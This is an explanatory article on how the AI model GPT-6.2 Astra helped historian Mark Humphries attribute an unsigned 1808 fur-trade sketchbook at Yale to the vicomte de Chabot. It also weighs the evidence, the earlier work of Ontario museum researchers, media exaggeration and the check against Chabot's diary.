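# How GPT-6.2 Astra Identified the Artist of an Anonymous 1808 Sketchbook at Yale

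## The sketchbook and the journey it records

In autumn 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra, a then-unreleased AI model from the American company OpenAI, identified a French nobleman, the vicomte de Chabot, as the artist of an unsigned 1808 sketchbook in Yale University's Beinecke Library. The Canadian historian Mark Humphries had set the model this question as a test. His *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (2026) reports that the model answered after 22 minutes and pointed to a little-known diary, which then confirmed the identification. Humphries later learned, and reported in *The Implications of Fast History* (2026), that two museum researchers in Ontario, Abe Zettek and Shawn Patterson, had reached the same answer about two years before the model but had not published it.

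### The object and its pictures

The Beinecke, Yale's library for rare books and manuscripts, keeps the sketchbook under the shelfmark WA MSS S-4271. Humphries describes a mottled leather cover and 84 pages, 34 of them with pencil and ink drawings or watercolours. Most of the pictures are captioned, but only three are dated and none is signed.

The only writing in the book is short captions, so it contains no record of who was travelling, with whom or why. But the handwriting is unusual enough to recognise again. Its capitals stretch forward beneath the line, and the letter d has a long tail that loops back around the whole word.

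The artist started the book in March 1808. The first picture shows the Newfoundland shore from a passing ship, which suggests a newcomer, though a returning resident would have had the same view. The next drawings are of settled parts of Lower Canada, the British province that is now Quebec. They show the house of the loyalist landowner Sir John Johnson, southeast of Montreal, the fortifications at Chambly, and a few churches. The artist then travelled west, and a drawing of Chaudière Falls, on the Ottawa River at present-day Ottawa, is dated 8 June.

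The pictures continue beyond the falls into the Great Lakes. One, on the front of the seventeenth leaf, is captioned "Fort at St. Joseph's" and shows a British post on Lake Huron with many of its buildings labelled. The artist travelled as far as Fort William on Lake Superior, in what is now Thunder Bay, Ontario, then returned to Montreal. Later building has covered the original site, but a reconstruction of the fort as it stood in 1815 has been open to visitors a few kilometres upstream since 1973. Zettek is its curator.

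### The canoe route in 1808

In 1808, the route from Montreal to Fort William was the main supply line of the North West Company, a partnership of Montreal fur traders that dated from 1779. Its rival, the Hudson's Bay Company, had a royal charter with a monopoly over Rupert's Land, the territory around Hudson Bay, and could bring its goods in by sea. The Montreal traders asked for the right to ship through the Bay but did not get it, so they had to move everything between the St. Lawrence and the interior by canoe. Still, the North West Company made £144,000 from the trade in 1800, compared with £38,000 for the Hudson's Bay Company. The two firms merged in 1821 under pressure from the British government.

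No crew could paddle from Montreal to the distant posts and back before the rivers froze, so the company divided the trip at Lake Superior. Hired paddlers, the voyageurs, took trade goods from Montreal to the lakes in the ice-free months and then went home. Other crews, the *hivernants* or winterers, carried the goods into the interior and stayed to work at the posts.

The owners were similarly divided. Agents in Montreal hired the men, bought the supplies and exported the furs, while "wintering partners" lived inland, each managing a district and trading with the First Nations there. Every July the two groups met at the company's inland headquarters, which was first at Grand Portage on Lake Superior and by 1808 at Fort William.

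The canoes set off from Lachine, just above the rapids that stopped larger ships west of Montreal. They went up the Ottawa River past Chaudière Falls, crossed to Lake Huron, and entered Lake Superior through Sault Ste. Marie. Fort St. Joseph stood a little before Sault Ste. Marie, at the southern tip of an island. The places in the sketchbook follow this route in the order a westbound canoe would reach them, and someone at Chaudière Falls on 8 June was on the river at the right time for the July meeting.

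Most of the people in the canoes worked for the company as paddlers, guides, interpreters or clerks, or owned a share of it. An outsider could also go if he knew the right people, though the evidence for this is thin and the best of it concerns Chabot himself. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026), a news report on the case, cites a Montreal trader's diary in which Chabot leaves for the interior that June with William McGillivray and William McKay. McGillivray had been the North West Company's chief partner since 1804, and this was probably his regular summer trip to the meeting. It is hard to say how many other visitors travelled this way.

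### What the war destroyed

The artist drew Fort St. Joseph six years before it was gone. The British had started building it in 1797, and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Fort St Joseph National Historic Site of Canada* describes it as their most westerly post, important for the fur trade and for alliances with First Nations. According to Parks Canada's *Fort St. Joseph National Historic Site of Canada*, officers of the Indian Department held councils there and gave presents to Britain's allies, and a small village grew up beside the fort as traders came for protection.

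When the United States went to war with Britain in 1812, Captain Charles Roberts used the fort to organise the expedition that took Michilimackinac, an American-held fort to the southwest, on 17 July. The British then abandoned Fort St. Joseph. In 1814 an American fleet came to retake Michilimackinac. According to Ontario Heritage Trust's *American Raid on Sault Ste. Marie 1814*, the Americans burned the empty Fort St. Joseph on 20 July, and the next day 150 soldiers and sailors landed at the North West Company's depot at Sault Ste. Marie. The traders had been warned and had already left. The raiders razed the sawmill, storehouses, dwellings and stables, destroyed the canal lock and set the schooner *Perseverance* on fire.

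Archaeologists have since uncovered the ruins of Fort St. Joseph, which are open to visitors. When Humphries visited in 2019, he noticed that few pictures from the fort's own time had survived, leaving the purpose of some excavated buildings uncertain. A view from 1808 with labels on the buildings can help answer that question. It was drawn only six years before the fire, so it should show the fort much as it was in its last years. Humphries also claims that the sketchbook as a whole is the only visual record of a number of Great Lakes sites lost soon afterwards. That is one historian's judgement, and an unknown drawing in another private collection could disprove it.

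How reliable the labels are depends on who wrote them. A visitor who spent one afternoon at the fort might mistake a storehouse for a barracks, but an officer would be less likely to. If the artist is known, a historian can also check the drawings against the artist's letters, companions and career, instead of relying on the book alone.

### Provenance

Researchers usually start with an unsigned object's provenance, the record of who has owned it and when. If a sketchbook has come down through one family, the artist may well be an ancestor. This sketchbook's record is poor. In his first post, Humphries writes that it had apparently been in private hands for decades before Yale bought it from an antiquarian bookseller in 2020. In his second, he writes that Yale acquired it from a private collector less than two years before December 2022, which would most naturally mean 2021, or the last days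 of 2020 at the earliest.

The two versions may describe one sale, since booksellers often act for collectors and a book bought in one year may not reach the library until the next. But Humphries does not reconcile them, so the safest statement is that Yale acquired the sketchbook in 2020 or shortly after. The difference matters little for identifying the artist, because the ownership record goes back only some decades, nowhere near 1808, and contains no names that could be traced to a family.

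### What an attribution is

An attribution is a reasoned claim about who made an anonymous work. Even a very well supported attribution may be revised if a better document turns up. The kinds of evidence used for attributions differ a good deal in what they can prove, and the sketchbook shows these differences well.

The sketchbook's places and dates mostly serve to rule people out. The artist drew Chaudière Falls on 8 June 1808, for example, so anyone known to have been in London that day can be excluded. With three dates and a series of captioned places, a researcher can exclude nearly everyone alive at the time, but too many people remain. Radar Digital puts the number who travelled the same route in the early nineteenth century in the thousands. Only a fraction of them can have gone in the summer of 1808, and fewer still had arrived by sea that spring and could draw. Even then, this kind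 of narrowing can only produce a candidate, meaning a person who fits the known facts but has not been confirmed as the artist.

It would be circular to choose a candidate because he fits the route and then count that fit as confirmation. The test has to use evidence that played no part in choosing him.

Handwriting can supply such a test if there is a second text that the candidate certainly wrote, preferably from about the same years, and if both texts have enough unusual features. The sketchbook's captions contain few words, but their looping d's and forward-running capitals are unusual enough to be useful in a comparison. Ordinary letter forms would prove much less, since people who learned to write from similar teachers often write alike. Drawing style can also be compared if signed drawings by the candidate survive, but this is more subjective, and amateur artists of the period tended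 to learn from the same few manuals and drawing masters.

The best evidence for an attribution is a document that connects a particular person with a particular picture, such as a letter or journal in which the writer mentions sketching a certain view on a certain day, because the attribution then doesn't depend only on judging a resemblance by eye. Such a text can be wrong or forged, and two travellers in one party might both have sketched the same fort, so it is strongest when the handwriting also matches. Chabot's diary offered both kinds of support. Radar Digital reported on 26 November 2026 that the handwriting, the itinerary and a description of one of the pictures together settled the matter for Humphries, but that this was still a researcher's attribution and Yale had not formally changed its catalogue.

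### The model

GPT-6.2 Astra is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out instructions in ordinary language. It can also read images, search the web and work alone for long stretches, choosing each step based on the results of the last. One such session, from the user's instruction (the prompt) to the final answer, is called a run. OpenAI released the model on 17 November 2026, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's model for "your hardest projects". In OpenAI's tests, reported by Riley (2026) in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work*, it scored 5.2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on an exam of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost, and 9 percentage points higher on a test of scientific tasks. Humphries had access from late October. Before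 the sketchbook, he had the model correct an 8,002-row transcription of a merchant's daybook against 353 page images. It finished in a few hours by redoing the ledger's sums and looking for entries that didn't add up. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had done the same job less thoroughly. Humphries found the new model's prose strange, with cryptic answers that looked wrong at first but proved technically correct, and he found its work sound every time. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports complaints from other early testers that the GPT-6.2 models got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before a task was finished and gave confusing replies. OpenAI replied that some of these reviewers had missed improvements it made just before the release, but conceded that the experience of using the models could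 be better.

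## Who had looked for the artist before

Humphries made the earliest known search for the artist. He is a history professor at Wilfrid Laurier University in Waterloo, Ontario, and has studied the fur trade since the pandemic, according to *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on his interview with Business Insider. In 2022 he was working on the authorship of *Travels and Adventures in Canada and the Indian Territories*, the memoir of the fur trader Alexander Henry. By his account, he came across an entry for the sketchbook while going through the Beinecke's catalogue. He spent many hours over the following years trying to identify the artist, without success.

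Few other people had the chance to look for the artist. Yale had owned the sketchbook for about two years at most and had not yet put it online, so Humphries had to work from scans that the library sent him.

### The letter to Parks Canada

One of the scans showed Fort St. Joseph with its buildings labelled. Humphries remembered from his 2019 visit that there were few pictures of the fort, and thought its staff might want to see this one. In December 2022 he wrote to Parks Canada, the federal agency that looks after the site. After some discussion, he sent the agency's field historian for Ontario a copy of the drawing and the Yale reference in January 2023. Nobody in the exchange yet knew who the artist was.

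They corresponded a little more, but after that winter Humphries heard nothing and assumed the matter had ended. When he took his family back to the fort in the summer of 2026, he didn't see the drawing on display and decided it must not have been very important.

That autumn he was looking for an obscure but well-defined historical problem, with no solution online, to put to GPT-6.2 Astra, and the sketchbook seemed to qualify. On 24 November he published the model's answer and added that a human would be unlikely to replicate what it had done.

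### Zettek and Patterson

Two people had already identified the artist as Chabot. Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park, received Humphries's post by email and told Humphries that he had been trying to identify the artist for the past few years. He and Patterson had settled on Chabot about two years earlier, probably around late 2024. Zettek later found the diary too. Humphries reported this on 7 December 2026, partly so that the two men would get credit for what he calls a historically important discovery.

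Humphries had unknowingly prompted Fort William's search. In the winter of 2023, a historian at Fort St. Joseph forwarded what Humphries had sent to Parks Canada, which is presumably how the drawing reached Fort William. The park had good reason to be interested, since the artist had been there only seven years before the date its reconstruction portrays.

It is less clear how they got from the drawing to the name. Humphries describes their research process as remarkably similar to the model's, which suggests that they too compared the places and dates in the sketchbook with other records of travellers on the route. They may have used different documents, though, and it would be useful to know which. If both searches depended on a single source that puts Chabot in the canoes that summer, an error in that source would have misled both. If they reached him through different sources, their agreement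 is much better evidence that he was the artist.

Neither search drew on the other. Zettek and Patterson had finished long before the model existed, and none of their work was online for the model to find. The two searches shared only the sketchbook at the start, which Humphries had brought to the attention of both.

In Ontario, Zettek and Patterson had the name before they found the diary, so the diary can't have been their reason for choosing Chabot. It is therefore a fair test of that choice. The model also named Chabot before Humphries had compared the diary with the sketchbook.

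Nothing was online because the two men were working on a museum exhibit that people could see only in person. Museum research often ends up on a wall label or in a file for the guides, and a curator with an exhibit to finish may never write an article. Someone searching the web or the scholarly journals in 2025 would therefore have found an anonymous sketchbook and no sign that anyone had identified the artist.

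This account comes from Humphries, who heard it from Zettek, so the dates are approximate. There is some reason to trust it, because it contradicts what Humphries had told a large audience two weeks earlier, that humans were unlikely to manage the task. But it also helps him answer some readers' objection that identifying the artist wasn't typical of what historians do, since he could now say that a professional historian had been working on the same problem. He therefore had a motive to stress how alike the two searches were, though little reason to invent the earlier one.

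The Ontario search is also difficult to compare with the model's 22 minutes. It lasted from the winter of 2023 to late 2024, somewhat less than two years, but a curator has plenty of other work, and Zettek and Patterson could have spent only a small fraction of that time on the search.

Humphries had already softened his claim before the December post. 凤凰网 reports that in the interview of 25 November he said people could do the same investigation, but they would have to check each of the hundreds of names in the records the model consulted, and probably no one would want to spend years on that. This was a reasonable guess about an academic historian with other projects, but less reasonable about a museum at the place where the journey turned round, whose staff had a use for the answer.

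### "Two centuries" of mystery

Several news reports gave the puzzle a much longer history than it had. 凤凰网 writes that Humphries solved a mystery that had lasted 200 years. Geekweek's Polish headline, *Tajemnica sprzed 200 lat rozwiązana w 22 minuty. AI zidentyfikowała autora szkicownika*, is more careful, perhaps by accident. It calls the case a mystery "from 200 years ago", which could just mean that the sketchbook is that old. That would be about right, since the sketchbook was 218 years old in 2026.

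For most of the two centuries after 1808, there is no evidence that anyone wondered who the artist was. Chabot lived until 1875, and his family or friends may also have known that the drawings were his. It isn't clear when the last person who knew died or when the sketchbook left their possession. It then spent at least decades in private ownership, where historians had little chance to see it. Some owner may have wondered about the artist, and the bookseller who handled the sale to Yale probably did, because a named artist usually makes a sketchbook easier to sell, but none of them is known to have investigated.

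Yale acquired the sketchbook in 2020 or shortly after, Humphries noticed it in 2022, and Zettek and Patterson had a name by about the end of 2024. Researchers could therefore have worked on the question for around four years, and about two years passed between the first known attempt and the first known answer. That is quick for an unsigned album by an amateur, and it suggests that the artist had stayed unidentified more because few people had looked than because the problem was hard.

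### "Almost impossible"

The other phrase, "almost impossible", has its earliest known use about the sketchbook in a TechRadar article of 25 November, the day after Humphries's first post. The full headline of *ChatGPT-6.2 Astra solves a historical sketchbook puzzle* (Nield, 2026) includes the claim that "experts described" the puzzle this way. A second headline on the article omits the experts and quotes "significant historical discovery" from Humphries's post.

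No expert is known to have called the puzzle almost impossible. The closest match is Humphries's statement that he decided to give the model "what I thought would be an impossible task". He is an expert, but he is only one person, and he was explaining why he had picked this question to test the model. He had tried it himself without success and expected the model to fail too. The phrase may also come from his remark that a human would be unlikely to replicate the model's work, since "almost impossible" is a fair paraphrase. But he gave that opinion after seeing the result, and it turned out to be mistaken.

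The web page of Humphries's post, however, records a change about two hours after Nield's article came out, so an earlier version could have contained the exact words. Even then, the plural "experts" would have little support, because the only other specialists known to have worked on the problem, Zettek and Patterson, had solved it.

The difference affects how impressive the result sounds. One historian tried in his spare hours and failed, while two others succeeded. This is compatible with a problem that was tedious, needed some luck, or depended on knowing where to look. If several experts had studied the sketchbook and given up, that would be decent evidence that the problem was very hard.

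### Asking before calling a question open

Humphries had checked that there was no solution online. This was the right check for a test of the model, because it meant the model couldn't simply look up the answer. But a web search can't settle whether anyone had solved the problem.

The people most likely to know who the artist was were at the places along the route. A historic site has few pictures from its own period and has staff whose job is to interpret them, so a new picture gets close attention there even if it is a minor item in a large library. Humphries understood this in 2022, when he offered the drawing to Fort St. Joseph. But he wrote to tell the staff about the picture, and he does not seem to have asked them nearly four years later what they had learned from it. If he had emailed Fort William in October 2026, he would very probably have learned the artist's name and that the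 diary existed.

Before calling a question like this open, a researcher should write to the museums and sites depicted in the document to ask whether anyone there has worked on it. It is also worth asking the library that owns it who else has ordered scans, and asking the bookseller who sold it what the sale description was based on. If the last contact was several years ago, the researcher should write again, because silence from a museum, or an empty space on its wall, is weak evidence that its staff have found nothing.

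## How the model arrived at Chabot

Humphries ran the test in the Windows desktop version of ChatGPT. He writes that he asked the model to identify the sketchbook's creator, with "only minimal prompting". In Geekweek's retelling, he pointed it to the digitised sketchbook and asked it to find sources. Both could describe the same short instruction, but the difference matters a little because a request for sources would have covered documents such as the diary, whereas if he asked only who the artist was, the model looked for the diary without being told to.

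By then Yale had put the sketchbook online, so the model could examine its pages. In 2022, Humphries had come across a catalogue reference to an anonymous sketchbook of an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William and back. If the online record gives the same description, the model had the year and the route before it examined any drawings. It still had to identify the artist, and Humphries couldn't have revealed the name in his prompt because he didn't know it.

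The run lasted 22 minutes and one second, according to Radar Digital. The model used publicly available sources, some from the period and some by later historians.

Humphries also asked the model about the authorship of several documents from the fur-trade era, according to *OpenAI's latest model cracked a historical mystery*, Ammon News' reprint of a TechCrunch interview. For some, the model gave only qualified guesses. The article does not give the number of attempts, so it is hard to say how often the model did as well as it did with the sketchbook.

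### The answer and the reasoning behind it

The model named Chabot as the probable artist. It cited a diary entry that put him on the route at the right time and a footnote that cited a journal of his own, and it recommended consulting that journal. Anyone can check this output against the documents without trusting the model.

How the model got from one to the next is less certain. Humphries writes that the task required it to read through sources, develop a hypothesis from limited evidence and make an argument, which is how a historian would describe his own work. The output fits that description, but the model could have reached the same answer in other ways. It might have tried dozens of names and dropped them. Some of the material might also have been in its training data, and it might then have searched for documents to support a name it already had. A final answer usually gives the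 reasons in the order that makes the best case, which may not be the order in which the model found them.

Even the size of the search is unclear. Humphries spoke of hundreds of names in an interview with Business Insider. According to 凤凰网, these names were in the records the model consulted, but Geekweek's account of the same interview says ChatGPT listed them itself. Such a list would be good evidence that the model had worked through the possibilities systematically, but it may have ignored names that were only in the records. 凤凰网's version is probably right, since Geekweek also gets another detail of the search wrong, attributing the thesis that contained the footnote to Humphries.

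### Narrowing the field by hand

A reader can do part of the identification without the model by starting with everyone who might have been on the canoe route in 1808 and checking whom each group of drawings rules out.

| What the sketchbook contains | Who drops out | Who remains |
|---|---|---|
| The Newfoundland shore seen from a ship, in a book begun in March 1808 | Traders who had wintered inland, and Montrealers who had stayed at home | Newcomers, and residents returning from overseas |
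| Sir John Johnson's house, the fortifications at Chambly, churches | Hired men who went straight to the canoes | People with free time that spring and probably some introductions |
| Chaudière Falls, dated 8 June | Anyone known to have been elsewhere that day, including crews already far to the west | People going up the Ottawa River in early June |
| Fort William, then the return to Montreal | Soldiers posted to Fort St. Joseph, and traders bound for the interior | Paddlers, the company's Montreal agents, and guests |
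| Watercolours and captions in a practised hand | Nearly all the paddlers, few of whom could write | Agents and guests |

The canoe trip from Fort St. Joseph to Lake Superior rules out a lieutenant who sailed from England that spring to join the fort's garrison, since he would have had no business on the lake. He would otherwise fit the evidence, because he had crossed the ocean, had a professional reason to draw the works at Chambly, and would know which building at the fort was which. Many officers of the time had also learned to draw as part of their training. The trip also rules out a new recruit to the Indian Department. A young clerk fresh from Scotland would have gone as far as Fort William, but the North West Company usually sent its new clerks on to the inland posts for years, so he would not have been back in Montreal that season.

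McGillivray, the company's chief partner, is harder to exclude. He could write, and he went to Fort William for the summer meeting and came back. If he had spent the winter in Britain, he could have seen Newfoundland from a ship in March. The main argument against him is that he had known the country for years and had little reason to fill a book with the churches and waterfalls a visitor would draw.

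The date at Chaudière Falls is the strongest constraint, provided that the artist wrote it on the spot and not later from memory. The drawing of Johnson's house is the weakest. It suggests that the artist had access to prominent households, but an artist can draw a house from the road without knowing the owner.

Chabot was French, but the English caption on the picture of Fort St. Joseph does not rule him out. Radar Digital reports that he had served in the British Army, so he might well have labelled his drawings in English. A researcher who inferred from the caption that the artist was British, and considered only British travellers, would have excluded him at the start.

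The artist was therefore most likely a well-connected visitor who travelled as the company's guest in June 1808. Naming the artist required finding a record of who was in the canoes.

### Frobisher's dinner diary

The name was in the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur trader who had been a leading figure in the North West Company. SNAC's *Joseph Frobisher diary*, an entry in an online catalogue of archival records, gives the title as "Diary of Memorandums and triffling Occurrences". Frobisher began it on 1 January 1806 and last wrote in it on 23 August 1810, about three weeks before he died. It fills 122 small pages. An average page covers about two weeks, so most of the entries must be brief. McGill Library, which has the diary among Frobisher's papers, describes it as "mostly a record of where he dined".

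This source is a good place to look for a guest. The company's contracts and accounts mainly list the men it paid, so a visiting nobleman was more likely to appear in the private notes of the people who entertained him. Frobisher's dinner companions included some of his old colleagues from the fur trade.

According to Radar Digital's summary, Frobisher noted in his entry for 6 June 1808 that Chabot had left for the interior with William McGillivray and William McKay. Two days later the artist was at Chaudière Falls, nearly 200 kilometres up the Ottawa River. That would have been very fast for a loaded freight canoe, but the company's partners travelled in lighter canoes with picked crews. If McGillivray's party left on the day of the entry or shortly before, it could have reached the falls in time. A date of 6 June on the drawing would have been hard to reconcile with the entry, and a date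 late in the month nearly as hard.

It isn't clear whether the model read the entry in scans of the pages, a transcript, or a quotation in a later book. If it used scans, it had to read the handwriting as well as find the right line. McGill Library's *Browse Fur Trade Fonds*, an online listing of the library's fur-trade collections, includes the diary, and SNAC lists it under the libraries of the University of California, Berkeley.

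The entry, at least as Radar Digital summarises it, places three named men on the river, along with an unknown number of paddlers and perhaps other passengers whom Frobisher left out. It does not mention drawing. Chabot is the best candidate of the three only on grounds of plausibility, because he is the most likely to have been new to the country.

Chabot is a common surname in French Canada, so unless Frobisher added a title, a reader could easily take the passenger for a local merchant or clerk. To be sure he was the vicomte, a researcher would want other evidence that the vicomte was in Canada in 1808.

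### A footnote about another subject

The model found a reference to Chabot in a doctoral thesis from the University of Leeds. Reboul's *French Emigration in Great-Britain in Response to the French Revolution* (2014) studies the thousands of people who left France after 1789 and took refuge in the British Isles. Its chapters cover charity, language, the laws on foreigners, and the trades by which the exiles tried to earn a living. One of its more than 900 footnotes cites Chabot's journal of his travels in Canada.

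Chabot interested Reboul because his family belonged to this exiled nobility. Reboul also mentions that Louis-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, who is almost certainly the same man under a shorter form of his name, married a childhood friend in 1809, a year after the canoe journey. She was Isabella, the daughter of the Duke of Leinster, and her family considered it a bad match. An appendix lists the unpublished memoirs of an older member of the family, Charles de Rohan-Chabot, comte de Jarnac, a soldier who left France in 1791. Chabot's journal was therefore relevant to a historian of the exiles as another document from a family already under study, even though it described Canada.

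In a TechCrunch interview reprinted by Ammon News, Humphries said that "fur trade historians, Canadian historians, would never read that". This is plausible, because historians tend to find sources through library catalogues, colleagues and the footnotes of other books in their field. Someone looking for the artist would have searched for Fort William, the North West Company or travellers' accounts of the Great Lakes, but the thesis has Great Britain in its title and no chapter on Canada. Humphries added that Reboul had used the journal in only one footnote, for a purpose unrelated to the fur trade, so even a Canadian historian who leafed through the thesis could have missed it.

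Publication did little to change this. Reboul turned the thesis into a book in 2017, and Carpenter (2018) praised it in *H-France Review*, a journal for historians of France, for connecting the British and French sides of the emigration. The review would have brought the book to the specialists who needed it, but few of them would have had any reason to wonder who drew a British fort on Lake Huron.

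The thesis is free to read online, and the Frobisher diary is in a well-known collection in Montreal, but the people who knew about one had little reason to look at the other.

The thesis is much easier to find for a researcher who already has Chabot's name. A search for "Rohan-Chabot" together with "Canada" or "1808" can lead to it whatever its subject, because the search matches words. The model probably found it this way, and Radar Digital gives the same order of events, with Frobisher's diary as the first clue. Ammon News instead presents the footnote as the breakthrough that led the model to Chabot. That could be right, but it would mean that the model was reading theses about French refugees before anything in particular suggested that the artist was French.

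If the name did come first, the discovery of the footnote is easier to explain. A person who had noticed Frobisher's entry and taken the passenger for a French nobleman could have typed the same search. Getting that far was difficult because the entry is one line among years of dinner engagements, and nothing in it suggests that the traveller could draw.

### Predicting what the diary would prove

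The footnote cited the diary, which was on microfilm in an archive, but the model could not open it. According to Radar Digital, the diary is in the Lafayette Collection, with copies at Cleveland State University in Ohio. Humphries says the model still predicted that the diary would prove its hypothesis if someone examined it.

The model could make this prediction without special insight into what Chabot had written, because any journal of the trip in his own hand would provide handwriting and an itinerary to compare with the sketchbook, and perhaps a mention of sketching. An experienced historian who saw the citation would have ordered copies for the same reasons.

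The prediction was still useful because it could have failed. The diary might have shown that Chabot was in Montreal on 8 June, or its handwriting might have looked nothing like the captions. Either result would have been strong evidence against Chabot being the artist, though a historian would first have had to rule out that a secretary kept the diary or a companion wrote the captions.

However, "prove" was a strong word to use in advance. The diary could have matched the route perfectly but been in a hand too ordinary to identify and never mentioned drawing. Anyone else in the same canoes would have had the same itinerary, so such a diary would have only slightly strengthened the case for Chabot. When the model recommended the diary, there was no way to tell whether it would be that kind. Humphries ordered reproductions, and the diary supported the attribution to Chabot.

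Humphries suspects that OpenAI trained the model heavily on tasks with definite answers, such as mathematical proofs, and that this is why its prose becomes strange when it has to give a result on incomplete evidence. The sketchbook was unsigned, so the model had to work from incomplete evidence. It named a probable artist and the document Humphries should read next.

### The same question put to Fable 5.2

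Humphries repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Radar Digital reports that Claude also named Chabot as the probable artist, after about 35 minutes, but did not find the diary.

In this run, Fable 5.2 reached Chabot without the diary, which makes it more plausible that GPT-6.2 Astra also had the name before it found the footnote. Fable 5.2 also did not mention the diary, which suggests that it did not look up the answer. Humphries's post describes the diary at length, and a model that had found the post would almost certainly have mentioned it.

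The two models' agreement adds only a little to the case for Chabot, because they can search the same web, have probably learned from many of the same texts, and may both have relied on Frobisher's entry.

From Fable 5.2's answer alone, Humphries would have known that a French nobleman left Montreal at about the right time in the right company. That is a good reason to suspect Chabot, but to test the name, Humphries would have had to find a sample of Chabot's handwriting himself. Army records might contain a letter, or a French archive might hold family papers, but he would not have known whether anything useful survived. If he found nothing, he could not have confidently published the name or ruled it out.

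A historian who receives a plausible name with no way to check it may spend weeks in archives before giving up on it. If the model also identifies a document that would settle the matter, the historian can order copies and may learn from the first few pages that the name is wrong. This is especially important when the records contain hundreds of people, because a model can produce plausible names much faster than anyone can investigate them.

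A name alone is still useful. Zettek and Patterson were in much the same position when they settled on Chabot, and Zettek later found the diary. Humphries could likewise then have asked Fable 5.2 where any of Chabot's papers were, and that might have been enough to find the footnote.

The comparison also does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this kind of research. Each model has only one reported run, and language models often take different paths when given the same question twice. On a second attempt, Fable 5.2 might have found the footnote and GPT-6.2 Astra might have missed it.

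## Checking the name against the diary

When the run ended, Humphries had a plausible name and a reference to a manuscript he had never seen. What he could learn from it depended on who Chabot was and what kind of diary he had kept.

### Chabot

The vicomte de Chabot belonged to the Rohan-Chabots, a leading French noble family before the Revolution. He was about nine when the Revolution began and 27 or 28 when he travelled to Fort William. The comte de Jarnac, the soldier whose memoirs Reboul lists, was probably his father. Jarnac left France in 1791, and if he took his son with him, Chabot went into exile at about eleven.

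His marriage to an Irish duke's daughter fits this, since he could hardly have known her as a child if he had grown up entirely in France. He probably learned English young, so English captions in his hand would not be surprising. Radar Digital places him in Canada for part of 1808, and his wedding in 1809 also suggests that his stay there was short.

His reason for going is unclear. Radar Digital's one line about his army service gives no regiment or dates. Britain took many exiled French nobles into its forces in the 1790s, some into regiments raised for them and others into existing ones. Chabot may have left the army well before 1808 and crossed the Atlantic as a private traveller, or he may still have been an officer, on a posting or on leave. A posting is plausible because Britain reinforced its North American garrisons in case of war after a British warship fired on the American frigate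 *Chesapeake* in June 1807. The Army Lists, printed registers of officers by regiment, should show whether he held a commission in 1808.

The answer would affect how historians read the drawings. Britain was at war with Napoleon, and a Frenchman who drew the fortifications at Chambly and labelled the buildings of a frontier post would normally have worried the authorities. They had less to fear from a royalist exile who had served in their own army. If Chabot was still an officer, he may have drawn the forts partly for his superiors, and his labels would deserve more trust than a tourist's. The churches and waterfalls seem more like the subjects of a curious traveller, though an officer on leave could have drawn them too.

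### The manuscript and its archive

The diary has about 162 handwritten pages and survives on microfilm in the Lafayette Collection. The collection is presumably named after the marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. A marriage between his family and Chabot's would explain how Chabot's papers came to be there. Humphries, however, writes that the model found the source in "a paper archive". Both descriptions would be correct if the microfilm was made from original pages that an archive still holds.

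Humphries asked the archives for reproductions, received them and compared them with the sketchbook in the roughly one month between his first tests of the model and his post. That is enough time to look up particular days, but carefully transcribing 162 pages in an unfamiliar hand would usually take longer.

He considers the diary itself a major find for historians of Canada and the fur trade. According to Radar Digital, Chabot described life in Canada in detail, and the associated documents include letters, commercial records and information about the North West Company's activities. It is unclear why a visitor would have had commercial records. His hosts may have given him copies, or a later owner may have filed unrelated papers with the diary.

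The diary is interesting largely because Chabot was an outsider. The company's partners and clerks had little reason to describe things they saw every summer, and they had to keep working with the people they wrote about. As a guest, Chabot was more likely to explain how the canoes ran or what the traders ate, and he could be franker about his hosts. He also seems to have written at length. If the diary covers March to September 1808, for example, it averages about three-quarters of a page a day, while Frobisher fitted about two weeks on a page.

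The diary should also help historians date many of the undated drawings. At Fort St. Joseph, archaeologists can compare Chabot's descriptions of the buildings with the labels on the drawing and with the foundations they have uncovered.

Reboul had cited the diary, and Humphries later learned that Zettek had found it too, so Radar Digital's headline exaggerates in calling it "unknown".

### The dates and places

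Humphries found that the dates in the diary and the sketchbook coincided. According to Geekweek, he said Chabot had been in the right places at the right times. Only three drawings are dated, so he could compare at most three dates directly. The captions allow many more comparisons of places, but the canoe route fixed the order of most of those places.

The artist was at Chaudière Falls on 8 June, and Chabot arrived at Fort St. Joseph on 18 June. The canoe route between them is very roughly 750 kilometres long, so a party that covered it in those ten days averaged about 75 kilometres a day, including the portages, where the men carried the canoes and baggage overland. That pace suits a partner's light canoe better than a loaded freight canoe, which is consistent with Frobisher's note that Chabot left with McGillivray.

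The diary could have ruled Chabot out, so its agreement with the sketchbook is some evidence that Chabot was the artist. It is also good evidence against travellers who made the same trip in another month.

But it cannot distinguish Chabot from the people he travelled with. McGillivray and McKay, if they stayed with him, passed Chaudière Falls and landed at Fort St. Joseph on the same days. So did the paddlers, any servant Chabot brought, and any passenger Frobisher left out of his note.

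The early part of the sketchbook is more useful here because it covers the time before the canoe party formed. If Chabot's diary covers the spring and puts him off Newfoundland and at Chambly when the artist was there, that would rule out most of his later companions as the artist, but not someone who had come with him from Europe, such as a servant or a fellow officer. Neither Humphries nor the news reports single out the spring entries, but checking them would be a better test than checking another dozen stops on the Ottawa River.

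### The handwriting

A companion of Chabot's would have shared his itinerary but not his handwriting. According to Geekweek, Humphries thought the writing in the two books looked identical, but said he was no handwriting expert.

His opinion is still some evidence. He works with manuscripts of this period and had known the sketchbook's captions for about four years. He had noticed their peculiarities before he had a candidate, so he did not just pick out letters that matched the diary. But he knew whose diary he was opening, and he had read in the model's response that the diary would prove the case. People who expect a match tend to notice similarities and explain away differences.

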